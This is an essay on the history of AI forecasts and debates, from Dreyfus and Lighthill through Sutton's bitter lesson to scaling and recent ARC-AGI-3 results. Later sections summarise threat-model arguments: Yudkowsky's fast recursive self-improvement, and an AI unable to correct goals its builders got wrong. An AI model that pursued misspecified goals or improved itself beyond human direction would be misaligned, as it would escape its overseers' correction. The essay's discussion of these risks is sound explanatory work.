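In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research institute RAND, Dreyfus described the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation: early success, then optimism, then unexpected difficulties. Government agencies, for example, had spent about $16 million on translation in ten years and had learned mainly that language was more complex than anyone had suspected. He thought further progress in all three areas depended on pattern recognition, which had had no easy early successes.

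Dreyfus believed that people avoid these difficulties with three abilities that digital computers lack:

- They respond to things at the edge of their awareness without considering each one.
- They distinguish what is essential in a situation from what is accidental.
- They tolerate ambiguity, making a meaning only as precise as they need. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

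One of his examples, taken from Bar-Hillel, is the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers realise that the pen must be a playpen because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out.

Dreyfus also considered a bet on a horse race. A horse's age, jockey and past results usually matter most, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. He argued that a computer that checked every such possibility would never finish, while one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. He therefore divided intelligent activity into four areas. The last column of this table gives later results:

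| Area | Examples | Forecast in 1965 for digital computers | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word dictionaries, memorising nonsense syllables | Possible | Routine |
| Informal | Everyday language, riddles, distorted patterns | Impossible | Computers translate, converse and recognise objects in photographs |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, routine logic | Possible | Routine |
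| Complex formal | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Possible only to a small extent | Computers beat the best players at chess and Go |

He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but thought this would take far too long. For the near future, he recommended that people and computers work together, with people finding the interesting part of a problem and computers working out the details.

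### The reply from MIT

Papert worked at MIT, where Dreyfus taught philosophy, and replied to him in a draft memo. The memo is often insulting, but its main objection is sound. Papert accused Dreyfus of concluding that no program could do a task because he could not think of one that could.

Dreyfus argued that a computer could not handle context. The meaning of each word depends on the other words, he said, so the computer would have to work out the meaning of every word before it could work out the meaning of any. Papert answered with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Here too, each unknown depends on the other, but it is easy to work out that x is 100 and y is 1.

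He also thought that Dreyfus compared computers with an imaginary person who never overlooks anything, when most people at a racecourse don't know about the horse's allergy either. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine a million times as large might do.

Dreyfus's boundary between draughts and chess depended on a mistake in arithmetic. He wrote that a computer could explore all possibilities in draughts up to twenty moves ahead. With about seven legal moves at each turn, which Papert considered plausible, there are 7²⁰, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years. Draughts programs, like chess programs, therefore have to leave most possibilities unexplored.

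Dreyfus had also written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and made no prediction. But he had written that computers were probably near the limit of what they could do, and Papert pointed out that Dreyfus never specified what would count as a significant advance beyond that limit.

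### Who was right?

Dreyfus was right that context and common sense would be very difficult. Papert's equations show that words can depend on each other without creating a vicious circle, but the equations contain everything needed to solve them. The sentence about the pen does not give any sizes, so a program has to get them elsewhere and recognise that they matter. Papert admitted that ambiguity was "a serious problem" in practice, and the builders of Cyc worked on this problem for decades.

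Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of digital computers. He wrote in 1965 that significant progress in language would need "computers of an entirely different sort", but language models run on digital computers and handle the pen example easily. He overlooked the possibility that a very large number of exact operations could add up to a system that copes with vagueness. The success of language models does support his criticism of symbolic AI, because nobody gave them explicit rules about pens.

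Papert also made some poor guesses. He thought an intelligent system would need a great deal of knowledge, so the main barriers were money and a shortage of able people. He mentioned projects that might take a hundred person-years. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years without becoming generally intelligent. He also dismissed people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. The perceptron was roughly this kind of machine, and its descendants eventually succeeded where Cyc had not.

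### Mitchell's four fallacies

By 2021 neural networks had made researchers optimistic again, and Mitchell argued that they were repeating old mistakes, which she described as four fallacies. Later results have weakened her case against three of them. Her case against the fourth, the wishful mnemonic, which means describing programs with words for human abilities such as "understand", has held up best.

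The first fallacy described in Melanie Mitchell's "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of supposed first steps included Deep Blue and GPT-3, a language model that someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue's methods did not lead to a general system, but GPT-3's successors became much more general using the same basic approach with more computing power and further training. The description of GPT-3 now looks fairly accurate, although it is still a mistake to infer progress toward general intelligence from early success alone.

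The second fallacy is that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Mitchell gave conversation as one example of something hard for machines, but language models now do it well. Her point applies better to moving around and handling objects, where progress has been slower.

The third fallacy she describes is the wishful mnemonic, an idea she extended from the names of programs to the names of tests. Programs had scored higher than people on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and journalists reported that computers could read better than humans. But a program can do well on these tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Higher scores since then have not weakened this objection, because a test's name is not evidence of what the test measures.

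The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cited evidence that human thought depends on the body and emotions, and doubted that anyone could separate thought from them. Language models do a wide range of intellectual work without bodies, so this work does not require one. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, which may have supplied some of what Mitchell thought was missing. She also criticised Hinton's forecast that networks would need trillions of connections to understand documents as well as people do. Larger networks did become much better at working with documents, whether or not this counts as understanding.

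### Five checks, applied to AM

None of these mistakes requires dishonesty. McDermott wrote that most AI researchers were responsible people, and that people in other fields probably had equally bad faults. But he had made the mistakes he warned against, so knowing about them is not enough. Five checks would help, and AM is a good example because its results were real and hard to interpret:

- **Let someone else choose the problems.** Lenat chose AM's starting concepts, and these included bags, which made arithmetic easy to reach. A mathematician who had not seen the heuristics could have chosen another subject and written the starting concepts for it. Eurisko came closer to passing this check in the fleet tournaments, because other people had written the rules and its opponents were trying to win.
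- **Remove one part at a time.** AM had 243 heuristics and needed a couple of hours to make its main discoveries. Running it once without each heuristic would have taken about 500 hours, and Lenat later gave Eurisko 1,300 hours for a single game. Without CANONIZE, AM would have lost its route from lists to numbers. But if two heuristics can replace each other, removing either one makes no difference, and testing every pair would have taken 29,403 runs.
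- **Record what people do.** A log should include every name a person supplied, every run that person stopped, and every change to the code after a disappointing run. Readers could then see whether Lenat had written the step from equality to equal length with the result in mind. For Eurisko, such a log would have been better evidence than his estimate that he deserved 60 per cent of the credit.
- **Release the code.** With the code, other researchers could have discovered the limits of CANONIZE ten years before Haase reported them.
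- **State in advance what would count as failure.** Lenat could have announced that AM would fail as an open-ended discoverer if it stopped finding valuable concepts within, say, ten hours. It would probably have failed this test, although it had succeeded in rediscovering arithmetic. Simon and Newell's predictions of 1957 had a deadline, which is why people could tell that they were wrong about chess.

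The last check applies to critics too. If Dreyfus had said in 1965 how well a chess program would have to play to prove him wrong, he and Papert would have had much less to argue about.

### What the checks miss

A sound idea can produce a program that fails these checks if its builders have too little data or computing power. In the 1960s, neural networks with several layers would have failed almost any reasonable test, but it would have been wrong to conclude that they could never work.

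Formal tests also favour designs that do one measurable thing well. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a study of benchmarking in AI, contrasts these tests with peer review, which is slow but lets a view of what matters develop over time. Quantitative tests usually reward one or a few qualities, such as accuracy. An unfinished general system will often score lower than a specialised program on such a test, as Goertzel complained, even if the general system is more promising in the long term.

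Testing a design at several sizes is a partial remedy. If its results keep improving with more data or computing time, its builders have a reason to ask for more. AM's results got worse the longer it ran, which suggests that a faster computer would not have helped. But such tests would not have revealed the promise of the early multilayer networks, which needed a good training method as well as bigger computers. Until researchers had that method, larger networks would have performed little better.

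## What researchers concluded about the path to general intelligence

Researchers and funders had to decide what to work on next, even though a sound design can fail a fair test. They often relied on general conclusions about the field, and later events have tested most of these.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. Lighthill sorted the field into three categories:

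- Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters.
- Category B was a "bridge" between the other two, and consisted mainly of building robots that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job.
- Category C was computer modelling of the nervous system, to help biologists and psychologists.

Lighthill thought categories A and C had clear aims and had made some respectable progress, but he found B disappointing and doubted the reasons for doing it. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected A to become ordinary engineering within 25 years, C to merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers to abandon B. British academics and the Council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Researchers call such a period an AI winter.

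McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* objected that these categories had no place for the field's main work, the study of problem solving in its own right. Lighthill had also treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent disappointment, though AI researchers had known about it from the beginning. But McCarthy agreed that the field had faults, including the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. He also complained that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had published forecasts that failed. He thought one such scheme would probably succeed eventually, and asked the inventors to be more guarded until then.

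Lighthill was roughly right about advanced automation, since much of AI did become ordinary engineering. He was wrong to doubt that work on automation and the study of the brain could be usefully connected. Psychologists helped to develop neural networks as models of the brain, and the networks later became the main tool of automation. McCarthy wrongly thought that chess programs would need to recognise patterns as people do, and not just search better, to play at master level. Programs reached that level mainly by searching more positions. This happened too late for McCarthy to win a £250 bet, which he lost in 1978 when the chess master David Levy beat the best program.

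### The fall of expert systems

AI recovered in the 1980s, when companies rushed to build expert systems. A History of AI's *Belief Propagation* describes a 1984 conference session at which McDermott asked the audience to imagine a worst case in which, five years later, the big projects had led nowhere, the new companies had failed, and everybody was renaming their research to avoid the word "AI".

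The expert systems industry collapsed in about three years. Expert systems failed outside their specialities, and every added rule made them harder to maintain. XCON, which configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, had saved the company $25 million a year, but it came to need 59 technical staff and still could not keep up with new products. Cheap workstations undercut the special computers that ran Lisp, and Symbolics, which made them, went bankrupt. Usama Fayyad, who finished a doctorate in AI in 1991, recalled that no company would hire anyone from the field.

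Many researchers continued their work under other names and with narrower aims. For example, David Heckerman's program PATHFINDER was meant only to diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. It used Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed to combine uncertain evidence using the rules of probability. PATHFINDER covered 60 diseases and 130 symptoms, and it performed as well as the leading expert who had supplied its knowledge.

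### Shared benchmarks

Narrow tasks made fair comparison possible. From the mid-1980s DARPA, the American Defense Department's research agency, funded speech recognition research under new rules. Every team trained its program on the same recordings, an outside body kept other recordings for the test, and one formula gave every program's score. The usual formula is the error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If a person speaks 200 words and the program gets 12 wrong, leaves out 5 and inserts 3, its error rate is 20/200, or 10 per cent.

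Shared benchmarks made exaggeration harder and let funders see progress from year to year. They also let researchers show quickly that an unfashionable method worked. In the 2012 ImageNet competition for recognising photographs, the neural network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, a result that critics of neural networks could not easily dismiss.

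Hardly any benchmark measured generality. One team could build the best speech recogniser and another the best chess program without either learning how a system might apply knowledge from one task to the other. Researchers largely postponed that question. But benchmarks indirectly helped the development of general systems, because they encouraged researchers to use methods that learn from data, and the same methods turned out to work on many tasks.

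### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a conclusion from this history that many researchers now cite. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that use more and more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. He gave four main cases:

| Field | What researchers built in | What worked better |
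|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive, deep search |
| Go | Human knowledge, to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play |
| Speech | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep neural networks |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Deep neural networks |

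Sutton attributes this to researchers planning as if computing power will stay the same. A team might spend several years adding expert knowledge that makes its program ten times as efficient. If computing power at a given price doubles every two years, a rival can get the same gain by waiting less than seven years. The rival's program is also simpler, so it can often make better use of further increases in computing power. The lesson is "bitter" because building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher.

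The history of Go supports his view. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules, started from random play, and went on to beat that version by 100 games to none.

The older systems Deep Blue and Harpy are better described as combinations of human knowledge and search than as examples of one outperforming the other. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, but it judged them by some 8,000 features its designers had chosen, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Harpy, the most successful program in DARPA's speech competition of the 1970s, put human knowledge of words and pronunciation into one large network and then searched it.

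Sutton's lesson is also easier to apply in hindsight. It helps explain why Cyc disappointed, but it would have been much less help to Lenat in deciding what to build in 1984. To be useful, a general method has to improve enough with the computing power people can get, and Sutton gives no way to tell beforehand which methods will. AIXI is as general as a method can be, but no computer can run it. Friedberg's random changes to programs were also general, but more computing power would not have improved the results much.

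### Where the human work went

Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that people were still supplying intelligence to these systems, but in other places, such as the design of the network and the choice of training data.

His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. It applies the same small detector everywhere in a picture, because its designers know that an object can appear anywhere. If a detector covers 5 × 5 points and the network applies it at 40,000 positions, the network has only 25 weights to learn for that detector. Without convolution, it would need a separate detector for each position, a million weights in total, and training images that showed the object in many more places. Sutton had mentioned convolution as one of the few things modern networks build in, but the two men disagreed about how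 much that concession mattered.

Brooks also pointed out that such networks lacked people's ability to see a stop sign as red in almost any light. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. He argued that researchers who fix this by collecting and labelling more pictures are still putting in knowledge by hand. He thought researchers should count everything a method requires, including electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

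In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google came close to testing the argument about convolution. They cut pictures into patches and gave them to a transformer, a network designed for language that has much less knowledge about images built in than a convolutional network. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge therefore helped when data were scarce but was unnecessary when they were plentiful, much as Sutton would expect. But people had also designed the transformer, which supports Brooks's argument.

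Dynamically Typed's newsletter round-up, *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, includes other replies. One is that researchers successfully built human knowledge into their systems by trying many ideas and discarding the 99 per cent that failed, so the remaining 1 per cent was as important as the computing power. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, questioned the evidence. If researchers measure AI by well-defined problems such as board games, search and learning will naturally do well, because such problems have a clear score. Sutton's four cases all had one, so they are weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can say exactly what a good result is.

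A study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, cited in the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, found that the field had largely followed Sutton's principles. This shows what researchers chose to do, but they may have been following fashion as well as results. The article also describes reinforcement learning experiments in which general methods for stabilizing training helped more than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. These experiments are more direct evidence for Sutton's principles, at least in that field.

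### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Eurisko and Cyc

Lenat's two programs had been used as evidence in a different argument a decade earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected that one AI system might "go foom", meaning it would improve itself from obscurity to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many systems and their owners to improve together by trading tools and knowledge.

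Yudkowsky and Hanson's underlying disagreement was about what minds consist of. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could make a huge difference, because an insight lets a problem solver know which possibilities to ignore. He called Eurisko possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and thought it had stalled because it lacked such insight. Hanson replied that Eurisko's author, Lenat, had concluded that knowledge mattered more than architecture, and had started Cyc for that reason. Hanson thought anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

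Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless, and his test was to replace its words with meaningless symbols. Hanson objected that doing the same to a person would ruin their ability to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. If that is right, a program does not know the fact just because it stores the sentence. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees could not, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be a good place to start.

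Hanson also compared a mind to a city. A city works well because people have got thousands of details right, and no theory would let a planner design one vastly better than New York all at once. His example of self-improvement was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help itself build better tools. The team introduced the mouse and pioneered hypertext, but it never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

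Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had left the most important part, the human brain, unchanged. He thought an AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking could behave like a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones but keeps growing if each leads to 1.0006. As with seed AI, he had no measurements to show whether an AI's improvements would die out or keep growing.

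Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky expected new systems to learn for themselves, because each would represent ideas in its own way. Yudkowsky was right about this, and the builders of large language models did not start from Cyc. But Hanson was right that a capable system would need to inherit much of what people already knew. Language models acquired that knowledge by training on an enormous amount of text, which neither man had proposed. Hanson had even called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough. Whether text counts as raw data is debatable, since people wrote it to explain things to each other.

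Progress since then looks more like what Hanson described, with several companies improving over years and copying each other's methods. This does not settle the argument about sudden growth, because Yudkowsky's forecast was about a system that can redesign its own thinking, and people still direct most of the work on new models.

### What did Yudkowsky predict about neural networks?

In a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky described being asked whether he was using neural networks for AI. He answered, "I think emphatically not." He listed five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence, including running the best neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain. He wrote that two of the others, copying a brain and repeating evolution, would eventually work with enough resources, but he did not say the same of the neural network proposal. He compared people who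 hoped to succeed without insight to alchemists.

Yudkowsky had argued that it is hard to build a flying machine knowing only that birds somehow fly. Large networks nevertheless became the most general systems anyone had built, although their designers had no full theory of intelligence. Critics later treated his view as a serious misprediction by someone whose warnings about AI depend on his judgement. They answered that the Montgolfier brothers built a working balloon while believing that smoke made it rise, so people can learn a lot from trial and error even with the wrong theory.

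His defenders say he was rejecting the argument that a network should be intelligent because it resembles the brain, rather than rejecting networks themselves. That argument is still a poor one, even though networks succeeded. They also point out that he conceded such proposals might work and objected mainly on safety grounds, because nobody could predict what an AI would do without knowing how it worked. He was just as sceptical of traditional symbolic AI.

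Yudkowsky's defenders are right that he never called success with neural networks impossible. But a reader in 2008 would reasonably have concluded from his writing that scaling them up was unpromising, and he has since acknowledged underestimating them. He gave no probability or date, so it is hard to settle how wrong he was. His concern about understanding neural networks has held up better, since researchers still cannot fully explain how a large network reaches its answers.

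### From building AGI to alignment

Yudkowsky's main interest by then was alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. When he co-founded his institute in 2000, he assumed that a machine much more intelligent than people would also work out what was right. He later came to think that a program could get better at reaching its goals without acquiring better goals. The Gödel machine is a precise example. It uses its current utility formula to evaluate any change to that formula, so it has no basis for correcting one that its builders got wrong.

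This made finishing a seed AI look dangerous. The institute put off building one and studied the mathematics of agents instead, including how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of. By the early 2020s its leaders doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. They began campaigning for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

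Two pioneers of neural networks changed direction because their approach was succeeding. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him and Yann LeCun, moved his research towards safety. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI and written his doctoral thesis under Hutter, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and has long worked on safety there too.

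Critics argue that early work on alignment borrowed too much from the designs of its time, in which an agent maximises a fixed formula. A language model learns from human writing and may pick up human values in the process. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that any system capable enough to reshape the world will be dangerous if its goals are even slightly wrong, however people built it. They think training makes this problem worse than hand-written code did, because nobody directly chooses what the network learns.

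### The case for scaling and training

Researchers who see large trained models as the path to general intelligence rely partly on evidence that these models improve predictably with more computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that language models' error in predicting the next piece of text fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. A tenfold increase in C cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and a millionfold increase halves it. The gains are small, but they were steady enough for companies to plan around.

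The formula predicts a model's error but not which abilities it will have. Many of those abilities were unexpected, and companies have added to them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A single model can now write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems.

ARC-AGI-3, a recent test, was meant to measure how AI systems deal with the unfamiliar. It puts them in small game-like worlds without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around the model.

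The rise is strong evidence against the view that large trained models can only repeat what they have seen. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence, because companies had six months to prepare for this kind of test and because the test covers only one kind of novelty. The foundation did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

Supporters of scaling expect further scaling to produce systems that can do research. OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date makes this a useful prediction, although people could disagree about whether a system counts as a "researcher".

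### What Sutton, LeCun and Marcus think is missing

Sutton does not think language models fulfil his lesson. In a 2025 interview, he said that they imitate what people write and have no real goal in the world, so they cannot find out from the consequences whether they were right. He wants agents that learn from their own experience, and he predicts that they will overtake systems based on human text, which would be another example of the bitter lesson. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming already does this partly, but it usually ends before a model reaches its users, and Sutton wants agents to continue learning indefinitely.

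LeCun thinks the missing part is a model of the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 20 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. This calculation is less convincing because people who are born blind become just as intelligent with far less visual data. LeCun proposes networks that learn from video to predict what will happen, without predicting every detail, and then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the existing kind of language model as the central part of AI systems within three to five years.

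Marcus thinks networks do poorly on cases unlike their training data and need explicit symbols and rules, which is why he and Lenat proposed combining language models with Cyc. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", a year before GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors on many exams. Later in 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would pass fewer than three of five tests by 2029. The tests included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, explaining a film and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet, but the tests can still be used to check Marcus's prediction in 2029.

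The three critics expect different methods to help. It would support Sutton's view if a model that keeps learning after its release far outperformed other models. It would support LeCun's if robots that learn mainly from video succeeded, and Marcus's if adding symbolic rules made a system reliable where more training did not.

### Search, memory and proof checkers return

Some researchers think this argument overlooks how many methods current systems already combine. Many language models now work inside programs that let them search for information, keep notes, run code and try several solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a network trained to propose steps in a mathematical proof, a search through the possibilities, and a program called Lean that checks the logic of each step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though it needed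 up to three days for some of them.

AlphaProof uses search and logic, as the designs of McCarthy and Newell did, but training teaches it which steps are promising. GPS needed a hand-written table to choose its next step, and the Advice Taker needed people to state the relevant facts. Training lets AlphaProof avoid much of the combinatorial explosion, and wrong guesses do no harm because the logic checker, Lean, rejects them. This approach works less well outside mathematics and programming, because few subjects have a checker as strict as Lean.

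Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of a game. Those who favour combined systems can point to this difference of 37 percentage points. Supporters of scaling can answer that the same software would have done little for the models of March, and that later models will learn to manage their memory without special help. If they are right, the gap should shrink as models improve, but if it stays large on new kinds of tasks, the design of the whole system matters more than they expect.
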